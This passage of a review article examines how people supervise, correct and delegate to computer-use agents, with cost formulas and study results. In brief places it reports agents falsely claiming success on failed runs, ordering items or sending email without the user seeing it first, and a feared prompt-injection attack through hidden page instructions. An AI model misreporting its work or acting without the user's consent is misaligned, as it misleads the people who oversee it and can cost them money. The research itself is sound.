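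In one case, an agent had to act on a lunch invitation. It found the sender's phone number but failed to create the calendar event. The software saved the operation of finding a phone number, without the number itself. Later, in a task about an interview, the agent received this operation, found a different number in a resume, sent the text message and completed the task.

A memory like this could lead the agent to wrongly reuse old details, such as booking for two adults because the last trip had two. Chen and colleagues audited records of past runs to check for this. In 24 cases, the new task called for a different value. The agent recorded the right value in 20 of them and a wrong value in one, and the auditors couldn't decide the other three. In a partly overlapping set of 29 text entries, the agent put the correct value in the right place 23 times.

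The audit covers only cases where the agent recorded a new value after receiving a memory, which excludes 99 of the 165 cases where the memory concerned finding information. In the cases it covers, old details seldom carried over into new tasks. Without a comparison to agents that received no memory, the audit can't show whether the memory helped the agent find the right details.

In a separate experiment on 117 phone tasks, the agent completed 14 without any of the new memory features and 34 when it could keep track of progress and evidence within a task. Adding operations saved from earlier tasks raised this to 40, so most of the improvement came from memory within a task. The agent learned the saved operations from its own runs, without human corrections.

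### Several rounds of correction

People who use an agent regularly would correct it more than once, and each correction would change the workflow that the next one builds on. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested a similar process without human users. They had a model compare successful and failed runs of a task and write a plan for later runs. The agent then repeated the task, and the model revised the plan using the new results. All the agents had clarified instructions from the start.

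The table gives the share of tasks on which three runs all succeeded:

| Plan from earlier runs | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| First version | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| Revised version | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

GPT-5 improved in both rounds. Kimi improved in the first and declined slightly in the second. Claude became less reliable with the first plan, and the decline was statistically significant. The revised plan brought it almost back to its starting level.

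The researchers suspect that Claude's tendency to write code caused the problem. Code can change a file or setting without showing anything on the screen, so the model that read Claude's runs may have missed what made them succeed or fail. A person watching the screen could miss it too, and might save advice that makes the next run worse.

The model that wrote the plans also had access to which runs had succeeded, information that real users often lack. Someone who doesn't notice that a booking has the wrong passengers might save it as a good example, and the agent would then repeat the error.

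Liu and colleagues designed ReUseIt to collect guidance over time, but their experiment stopped after one round, so it doesn't show whether a user would need to correct the agent less often by the fifth or tenth booking. To test this, researchers would need to have the same people supervise a recurring task and count the corrections in each run, separating repeated mistakes from new ones. A comparison group would do the same work with software that deleted their corrections after every run.

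The researchers would also need to check the agent's results for mistakes. If people made fewer corrections in later runs, the agent might have learned from the earlier corrections, but the people might also have stopped looking for mistakes.

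## Does correcting an agent save the user work?

Correcting an agent saves work if it takes the person less time and attention than doing the task by hand. Few studies measure this directly. Some count the steps a person takes, but a step count leaves out most of the effort:

| Effort | In the flight booking | In a step count? |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Following the agent through the search form | No |
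| Finding the fault | Working back from an odd price to the passenger panel | No |
| Writing guidance | Explaining which plus sign to use | No |
| Taking over | Pressing minus for the child and plus for the adult | Yes |
| Checking the result | Reading the booking summary | No |

Someone could spend four minutes on this correction and still have a step count of two.

Failed runs also tend to take longer to watch. When Mozannar and colleagues ran Magentic-UI on WebVoyager without a user, successful runs took a median of 114 seconds and failed runs 237 seconds, probably because the agent kept trying other approaches.

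A user may have to search most of a run to find where it went wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*) had Claude read 95 failed runs by teams of agents and mark where each error began. The median error began 18% of the way through, and the median distance from there to the wrong output, or to the end of the run, was 67% of the run's length. In a 30-step run, the mistake would come at about step 5 and the wrong output at about step 25.

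### CowPilot's step counts

In January 2025, Ou and colleagues reported a trial in which CowPilot had a 95% success rate, with people taking only 15.2% of the steps. Three of the researchers acted as the users, working on 27 tasks across five websites from WebArena, a test for web agents.

| Who did the task | Success rate | Person's steps | Agent's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 0 | 5.48 |
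| Person with GPT-4o | 95% | 1.14 | 6.36 |
| Person with Llama 8B, a much weaker model | 81% | 4.15 | 4.77 |
| Person alone | 89% | 9.93 | 0 |

People took about a ninth as many steps with GPT-4o as they did alone. The difference in success is less certain. If three people each tried all 27 tasks, 95% and 89% correspond to 77 and 72 successes out of 81, a difference of only five. The agent also judged whether it had succeeded unless the user overruled it, so an error that neither noticed would count as a success.

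With GPT-4o, the agent took the final step in 52% of tasks, only slightly more than the 48% it completed alone. So in most of the tasks that people rescued, they probably finished the work themselves instead of guiding the agent to finish it.

Ou and colleagues didn't measure time, but their step counts show what would have to be true for CowPilot to save any. Suppose a person takes t seconds for each of their own steps and spends w seconds watching each of the agent's. Working alone takes 9.93t seconds, and working with the agent takes 1.14t + 6.36w. The agent saves time only if

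w < (9.93 − 1.14)t ÷ 6.36 ≈ 1.4t

If the user waits the full five seconds that CowPilot allows before each action, they save time only if their own steps would take more than about 3.6 seconds each. This estimate excludes the time GPT-4o takes to choose an action. A user who looks away can save more time, but they won't be watching to stop CowPilot from carrying out a wrong action.

### Magentic-UI's simulated helpers

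Mozannar and colleagues tested how much a little help could improve Magentic-UI, with a language model simulating the user. Magentic-UI's agents ran on GPT-4o and attempted 162 questions from GAIA, a test that can require browsing, reading files and writing code. One simulated user also ran on GPT-4o but had a human-written plan for each task. The other had no plan but ran on o4-mini, which is better than GPT-4o at many tasks.

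| Helper | Correct answers | Tasks in which the agent asked for help | Average requests in those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | – | – |
| GPT-4o with a written plan | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |
| o4-mini | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |

Magentic-UI seldom asked for help, but the helpers also gave feedback on its plan before each run and supplied a final answer when it produced none. The helper with the written plan supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, or about 29 of the 162. That helper raised the number of correct answers by about 35. The written plans often contained the correct answer, so some of the gain may have come from the helper's access to it. Mozannar and colleagues told the helper not to reveal answers, but it still revealed them in 6% of the tasks where Magentic-UI gave its own final answer.

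The paper describes the experiment as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real person can step in at any time and not only when asked. It also says the gain took a fraction of the effort of doing the tasks by hand. But the experiment used a model in place of a person, so it didn't measure the effort of stopping other work to read a plan, or of remembering what the agent was doing when it last asked a question.

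Of the 12 people who used Magentic-UI in person, eight complained about delays. Three disliked having to approve plan revisions they had requested themselves, and six saw no need to approve adding an item to a cart. Four wanted to change an earlier step and rerun the task from there, without repeating the steps before it. One participant said that watching the agent the whole time "defeats the whole purpose".

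Simulated users also tend to be easier to work with than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who acted as customers in 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users volunteered complete information early and were too cooperative. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to quietly try something else, while people were more likely to object. On a 0-to-100 scale of resemblance to real users, GPT-4o scored 71.2 and the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

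The choice of simulated user can also change the results. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones. Magentic-UI's gains of 12 and 22 points are larger than that variation, but they could have been quite different with real users.

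### Minutes spent on diagnosis and guidance

Liu and colleagues timed six participants in their first study, who spent an average of 916 seconds finding faults and 935 seconds writing guidance. The paper doesn't specify whether these times are for one task or all three, but they are almost certainly totals, because they add up to 31 minutes and the researchers allowed about 30 minutes for the three tasks. That works out to about 617 seconds per task. The agent's runs on these kinds of task averaged about 86 seconds, so correcting a run took roughly seven times as long as the run.

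The participants' totals all fell between 29 and 33 minutes, which suggests they used whatever time they had. They also explained their reasoning aloud, which may have slowed them down. Someone correcting their own agent might be quicker, or might give up sooner. One participant didn't want to spend long writing instructions for a task because "I would have already been able to do that myself". Participants were more willing to make the effort if the agent would reuse their guidance, for example in job or housing searches.

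The later study counted guidance but didn't time it. Each row covers 18 runs:

| What the agent had | Pieces of guidance | Average length | Total words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 17 | 56 words | about 950 |
| A learned plan | 17 | 43 words | about 740 |
| A ReUseIt workflow | 9 | 43 words | about 390 |

Participants wrote about half as many words for ReUseIt as for the learned plan, but word counts leave out most of the effort. Typing 43 words at 40 words a minute takes just over a minute, whereas participants in the first study spent about five minutes per task on guidance. If their edits were about as long, they spent most of that time deciding what to write.

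ReUseIt's practice runs also take machine time. If the software does them one after another, they take from about 15 minutes for a research paper search to 53 minutes for a flight search. They need little attention from the user, but someone who needs a flight now may not want to wait.

### When guidance pays for itself

Suppose it takes g seconds to find a fault and write guidance, and the guidance raises the agent's success rate by d. Whenever the agent fails, the user redoes the task by hand in r seconds. The guidance then saves an average of d × r seconds per run, so it pays for itself after n runs:

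n = g ÷ (d × r)

In Liu and colleagues' first study, g = 617 seconds and d = 0.054, the average gain from users' edits to a learned plan. The study doesn't report r, but if the task takes five minutes (300 seconds) by hand, the guidance saves 0.054 × 300 = 16.2 seconds per run. The user would then recover the time spent on guidance after 617 ÷ 16.2, or about 38 runs. That would take less than six weeks for someone who does the task every day, but more than three years for someone who books a flight once a month.

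The answer changes a lot with the length of the task and the size of the gain. This table keeps g at 617 seconds:

| Gain in success rate | 2-minute task | 5-minute task | 15-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points, as with edits to the flight plan | 206 runs | 82 runs | 27 runs |
| 5.4 points, the average for edited plans | 95 runs | 38 runs | 13 runs |
| 9.2 points, as with guidance on ReUseIt's flight workflow | 56 runs | 22 runs | 7 runs |
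| 31.9 points, if edits had removed every remaining failure | 16 runs | 6 runs | 2 runs |

The measured gains are uncertain, and if the true gain is zero, guidance never saves the user time overall. Better agents also leave less room for improvement. If an agent already succeeds 95% of the time, even perfect guidance can add only five percentage points, and on a five-minute task the user would need about 41 runs to recover the 617 seconds spent on guidance. Each added success saves more time on a longer task. For a job that takes 1.6 hours by hand, the median in OSWorld 2.0, a gain of 5.4 points would recover the same time in two runs. But finding the fault in such a long run would probably take much more than five minutes.

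The formula assumes that the user notices every failure. If they miss one, the loss from the wrong booking could be far greater than five minutes of their time. It also assumes that the guidance keeps working, but a redesigned website could make it useless before the 38th run. A user might also rerun the agent after a failure instead of doing the task by hand, which would make each prevented failure worth less. But colleagues can share a workflow, and ten of them would reach 38 runs after about four each.

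More importantly, the formula compares an agent that has guidance with one that doesn't. It leaves out the time people spend on every run, so it can't show whether they should use the agent at all. Suppose a person spends c seconds starting, watching and checking each run, and the agent succeeds with probability p. Delegating the task takes an average of c + (1 − p)r seconds, so it saves time only if

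c < p × r

Liu and colleagues' agent succeeded 73.5% of the time with edited plans. At that rate, to save time on a five-minute task, the user would have to spend less than 220 seconds on each run, and any time spent writing guidance would lower that limit. Checking alone can take that long. In the checklist experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people needed an average of 230 to 271 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer. But those tasks were research questions that could easily take more than five minutes by hand, so checking could still have been worthwhile.

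### Delegating a whole task or one step

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compares how long workers took with and without AI on tasks such as data analysis and logo design. The researchers recorded them working with whatever tools they liked. Workers who used AI for a particular step were 24.3% faster than those who didn't use it. Workers who relied on AI for the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and correct its work.

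This doesn't prove that delegating whole tasks slows people down. The workers chose how to use AI, and those who handed over everything tended to have less expertise. The evidence also comes from few workflows. About a quarter involved AI, and only a quarter of those, or roughly 6% of the total, used it for the whole task.

On tasks that both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time than people. A fast agent can still slow its user down if the user has to repair the result. In one data-analysis task, an agent got stuck finding the files. After a person gathered them, the agent completed the analysis 68.7% faster than the person working alone. This is only one example, but it suggests that a little help at the right step could save time.

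People may also find work easier without finishing it sooner. Sidekick's participants rated their work as less demanding with an agent than by hand, but their sessions had a fixed length, so the study could not measure whether they finished sooner.

### How many results need a review

A company with hundreds of similar cases can save work by having people review only the results that the agent is unsure about. This works only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. In one type of audit, the agent had to determine whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agents searched medical records with special tools instead of operating a screen, but whether confidence is lower on wrong answers is also a question for computer-use agents.

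Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence as a percentage. The researchers chose a threshold for each system and assumed that a person would review every verdict below it. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = (1 − e)a + eh

where e is the share of cases that people review, a is the agent's accuracy on the rest, and h is the share of reviewed cases that people get right. Chatrath and colleagues set h at 90%.

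Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own but needed different amounts of review to meet a target of 76% reliability:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Share of cases needing review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy on cases without review | about 78% | about 84% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |

GPT-5.4 needed about a third more reviews than Sonnet 5 because its confidence was a weaker indicator of whether its verdict was correct. Given one correct verdict and one wrong one, Sonnet 5 gave the correct one higher confidence about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, counting ties as half. Both arrangements exceed the target because the researchers aimed for 81%, as a safety margin, when they chose the thresholds on half the cases. They then tested the thresholds on the other half.

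An agent with a more informative confidence score can still need more reviews. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence predicted errors better than MiniMax's did, but Qwen needed review in 61.9% of cases and MiniMax in only 33.9%. An agent may state the same confidence for many cases, so a small change in the threshold can send many cases to reviewers at once. Qwen's nearest usable threshold went well past the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels and needed a review of every case.

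The 90% reviewer accuracy is a guess, because no reviewers took part. To meet the target, reviewers would need to get at least 67.7% of their cases right in Sonnet 5's arrangement and 80.5% in GPT-5.4's. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' checklist experiment, people judged 73% to 77% of answers correctly. Clinicians reviewing medical records might do better, but they would be reviewing the cases the agent found hardest.

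Difficult cases are likely to take people longer too, so reviewing 29.6% of cases could take much more than 29.6% of the original hours. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) describes how an organization could account for this. If the cases that still go to people used to take 40% of the working hours, and each now takes 50% longer, they will take 60% of the original hours. A person might need that extra time to work out what the agent has already done.

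## What makes people willing to hand tasks to an agent?

Researchers can study willingness to delegate by asking people what they would hand over, having them choose between two agents, or recording what they delegate when they are free to do the work themselves. These methods may give different answers, since someone might say they would let an agent book a flight, prefer one agent's booking to another's, and still book their next trip by hand. Most of the evidence comes from asking people what they would delegate.

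### What people say they would delegate

After nine people had reviewed ReUseIt's failure messages, Liu and colleagues asked them whether they would use web agents for their own tasks. One said they would write a very detailed workflow so that the agent behaved consistently. Another said they would trust and use the agent more if they had some control over its checks and recovery steps. Based on two participants' comments, the researchers warned that trust can collapse when an agent misreports its behavior. One of the two said agents often reported success on runs that had failed.

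All nine participants worked at one large company, and they watched recordings, so nobody was risking their own money or accounts. Liu and colleagues conclude that ReUseIt made people more willing to use agents. But their questionnaire covered only the messages and the guidance, so this conclusion depends on the interviews.

For *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine existing agents and interviewed eight practitioners to list what designers should consider. To see how people react to an agent as it works, they then had 20 employees of a large technology company try what the employees thought was a web agent. A researcher in another room was actually moving the mouse. Participants looked for vacation rentals or shopped online, and the researcher deliberately made mistakes on some tasks.

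| What the "agent" did | How participants reacted |
|---|---|
| Completed the task correctly | They liked seeing its actions, but generally said they wouldn't watch closely in real life |
| Received an ambiguous request | Some wanted it to guess if little depended on the choice, while others wanted it to ask |
| Got stuck in a loop | Many interrupted it and wanted to give it a new instruction |
| Chose the wrong option | Many interrupted, but several warned that someone who wasn't watching could miss the mistake |
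| Prepared to buy something | They wanted to approve irreversible purchases, though one expected people to relax about small ones after a few successes |
| Prepared to contact someone | They wanted it to ask first, and one found the prospect of a voice call "a bit scary" |

Cheng and colleagues don't count the reactions to each kind of run, so the study shows a range of opinions but not how common each was.

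Participants were also more comfortable delegating on websites they knew well. One said that if they were registering a bus card for the first time, they would want the agent to go step by step, even though little was at stake. This preference would lead people to delegate work they can check. In contrast, the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues often trusted a coding agent most when they didn't know the subject.

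In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer. They had it find a tuition deadline, email a professor, compare internships, plan a schedule and check that an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5. They trusted it least on the email task (3.10), which was also where they most wanted it to ask before acting (4.65).

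Checking the assignment didn't cause the same drop in trust as emailing the professor, although a mistake could have led to the wrong file being graded. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people withdraw trust more when an action is irreversible and visible to others than when the stakes are high. This is plausible, but the email was the only task in which the agent contacted anyone. For the assignment, it only had to identify the right file and check for missing materials. The study therefore can't separate the effects of irreversibility, visibility, and the awkwardness of writing to a professor.

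The students were also unhappy when the agent acted without showing them a preview, even if they rated the result a success. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret". The task was to draft and send an email, so the agent literally had permission to send it, but the students still expected to see it first.

### What puts people off

*Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied people's complaints about an earlier generation of agents. The researchers searched Reddit for the names of agents and words such as "mistake" and "fault", and kept 221 of the 1,850 posts they reviewed. They also interviewed 14 people who had used such agents. The search terms favored posts about problems, and the researchers acknowledge that their study can't show how common those problems are.

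The complaints include things that happened and things that people only feared:

| Concern | Reported experience | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| Money | An agent ordered two items by accident without telling the user | Hidden instructions on a page could make the agent act for an attacker's profit |
| Files | An agent stopped a long screen recording, and the footage was lost | An agent could delete everything on the computer |
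| Privacy | An agent took a screenshot after every action | A company could sell the data it collected |

Other users described plain failures. One asked for flights on the 19th and 26th, and the agent selected the 18th and 27th. Another waited over two hours for a task that would have taken three minutes by hand. Better models have probably made such failures rarer, but that won't necessarily reassure users who worry about where the screenshots go.

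Several interviewees kept using agents but restricted them. One used a phone feature that gives apps blank data in place of personal information, and refused to use an agent for sensitive business documents. Another ran the agent on a secondary device. A third confined it to one folder, and a fourth set time limits and a cap on how much text the model could process. Most of these precautions come from a single person each, so they may not be typical.

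Withholding information can also make the agent less useful. In one case, a user hadn't given an address, and the agent typed "example" into the address field.

Some people were put off before they began. One Reddit user never tried an agent because verifying an account seemed like too much trouble, and one interviewee wouldn't use an agent that responded too slowly. The interviews probably understate this reluctance, because Zhang and colleagues selected people who had already used an agent.

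### Which agents people prefer

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has much more data, but on a narrower question. Users submitted computer tasks, and two unnamed agents attempted each task on identical virtual machines. The users watched both runs, judged whether each was correct and voted for the better one. After filtering, the dataset had 2,201 votes on 12 agents, cast by 1,058 people, most of them paid participants.

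The votes give each agent a rating. If D is the first agent's rating minus the second's, the estimated chance that a user prefers the first is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D ÷ 400))

Some of the ratings were:

| Agent | Rating | Runs judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 52.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 49.9% |
| Operator | 1064 | 37.4% |
| CoAct-1 | 1043 | 41.8% |
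| GPT-5 | 1002 | 34.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 829 | 11.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4 is 103 points above Operator, so users would prefer it about 64% of the time.

Correctness mattered most. Across all 12 agents, the correlation between an agent's rating and its share of correct runs is 0.98, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. But the same person judged both correctness and preference, so someone who liked a run may have been more likely to call it correct.

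When both agents were correct, users didn't consistently prefer the one that was faster or took fewer steps. This is compatible with the complaints about slowness in Zhang and colleagues' study, because a person comparing two recordings isn't waiting for a flight to be booked, and both agents may be slower than doing the task by hand.

Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. A well-timed question may make an agent more appealing, but this pattern could have other causes. Wang and colleagues single out Claude Sonnet 4 and Operator for asking useful questions, and both were already among the stronger agents. An agent that asks four questions may also be stuck. Comparing runs by the same agent on similar tasks, with and without a question, would be a better test.

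Users also liked agents that tried to correct their own mistakes, and they sometimes preferred an agent that had failed but had understood the request and made some progress. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a close look at 100 selected cases.

People may vote for an agent they wouldn't use. Even the best agents in the comparison were right only about half the time, so a user could sensibly prefer Claude Sonnet 4 to Operator and give the task to neither.

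### What people actually delegate

Real choices are better evidence of willingness than votes or ratings. For *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), Dizon, Deja and colleagues built a website management program in which people could create, view, update and delete content themselves or ask an assistant to do it. The assistant connected directly to the software instead of clicking on the screen, but users still chose between delegating a task and doing it by hand, as they would with a computer-use agent.

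How much people delegated varied far more from person to person than from task to task. The researchers measured this with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variation between people ÷ total variation

The ICC was 0.50, meaning that differences between people accounted for about half the variation in how much they used the assistant. Dizon and colleagues conclude that delegation depends more on the user than on what the task demands. They also suggest that the main benefit of such an assistant may be reduced effort rather than greater speed.

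Pochampally and colleagues, by contrast, found that the same students trusted one agent much more on some tasks than on others. The findings may differ because editing and deleting content in a single program are more similar tasks than finding a deadline and emailing a professor. Trust ratings can also change from task to task without changing what people do. A student who gives the agent a 3 for trust, for example, might still have it write the email.

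Of the 14 people Zhang and colleagues interviewed, five had used agents to order food or drinks, more than for any other purpose. Others had used them to shop, look things up, post on social media or send messages. Most of the tasks that CowCorpus participants chose for themselves were searches for information. These choices lean toward everyday tasks with small consequences, but the CowCorpus participants were choosing tasks for a study, and 14 interviewees can't represent users in general.

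### Does being involved make trust better placed?

Several of these studies suggest that people want more control over an agent. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested with 248 people whether involvement also helps them judge when to trust it. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo and did six everyday tasks in a simulation. One group could edit the agent's plan, another could approve or change each action, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. The plans for three of the tasks had flaws.

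The table compares the group with no involvement and the group with both kinds. The trust figures follow from the published scores for the group with no involvement, and the risk ratings come from an earlier pilot study:

| Task | Perceived risk | Trusted the plan | Correct with no involvement | Correct with both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | High | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | High | 79% | 78% | 75% |
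| Book a TV repair | High | 90% | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Low | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | Low | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Low | 81% | 6% | 22% |

People trusted nearly every plan, whether or not it worked. 89% of people trusted the currency plan, even though it never produced a correct result without the user's help.

He and colleagues counted trust as well placed when a person trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted one with a lower rating. All four groups averaged 50% or 51% on this measure. Someone who trusted all six original plans would also score 50%, since half of them had flaws.

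The problem with this score is that its classification of these plans didn't match their results. The credit card plan counted as flawed, so people were marked down for trusting it even though it worked 78% of the time. The trip plan counted as good, although the agent nearly always went on to choose an unsuitable itinerary.

A second score avoids this by comparing people's trust after the run with whether the result was correct. Excluding tasks where the user's edits had made the plan worse, the four groups again averaged a similar 64% to 66%. Involvement made people less confident and took more effort, but it didn't help them tell correct results from incorrect ones.

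Approving each action did sometimes improve the results. In the trip task, doing so without editing the plan raised the success rate from 6% to only 23%, because some people noticed that the itinerary didn't match the request.

Editing could also make results worse. People who could change only the plan got the alarms right 75% of the time, versus 95% for people who couldn't change anything. One participant who found planning difficult said, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Leaving the default plan would have been a good choice for the alarms, but it guaranteed failure on the currency exchange.

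GPT-3.5-turbo is far behind current models, so the success rates are out of date. A better agent would also raise the trust scores, even if people got no better at judging when to trust it. If an agent is right 95% of the time, a person who trusts everything it does will be right to trust it 95% of the time.

### The right tasks, or only more of them?

Having more control over an agent may lead people to delegate more, though not reliably. *Plan-Then-Execute* cites earlier research in which people became willing to work with an imperfect system once they could modify its results. One of Liu and colleagues' participants expected to use an agent more if they had more control. TaskVM's users trusted it more than the chat interface, even though they were no better at intervening. But in the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment, involvement had no significant effect on people's ratings of trust in the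 agent. None of these studies shows that more control helps people choose better tasks to delegate. Participants in the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment didn't choose, because the agent attempted all six tasks.

Which tasks are right depends on both the chance of a failure and its cost. The condition for saving time was c < p × r, where c is the time spent supervising a run, p is the agent's success rate and r is the time the task takes by hand. If each failure also costs L seconds to put right, on top of redoing the task, the condition becomes

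c < p × r − (1 − p) × L

For a five-minute task that needs one minute of supervision, delegating to an agent that succeeds 95% of the time saves time on average if fixing a failure takes less than 75 minutes. At an 80% success rate, the limit is 15 minutes.

When people say what they would delegate, they seem to consider how bad a mistake would be. They are wary of handing over emails and purchases, where a mistake can be harmful or impossible to reverse, and this is often sensible. They seem less able to judge how likely the agent is to make one. Pilot participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* rated the credit card payment as high-risk and the trip as low-risk, but without the user's help the agent got the payment right 78% of the time and the trip only 6%.

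Using an agent for longer won't necessarily correct these estimates, because people learn only from the failures they notice. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time and its user misses half the failures, it will appear to succeed 90% of the time. In the five-minute example, the user would then accept tasks where a failure takes up to 35 minutes to fix, when the limit should be 15 minutes. More ways to edit the plan or approve actions would correct the estimate only if they also helped the user notice more of the failures.
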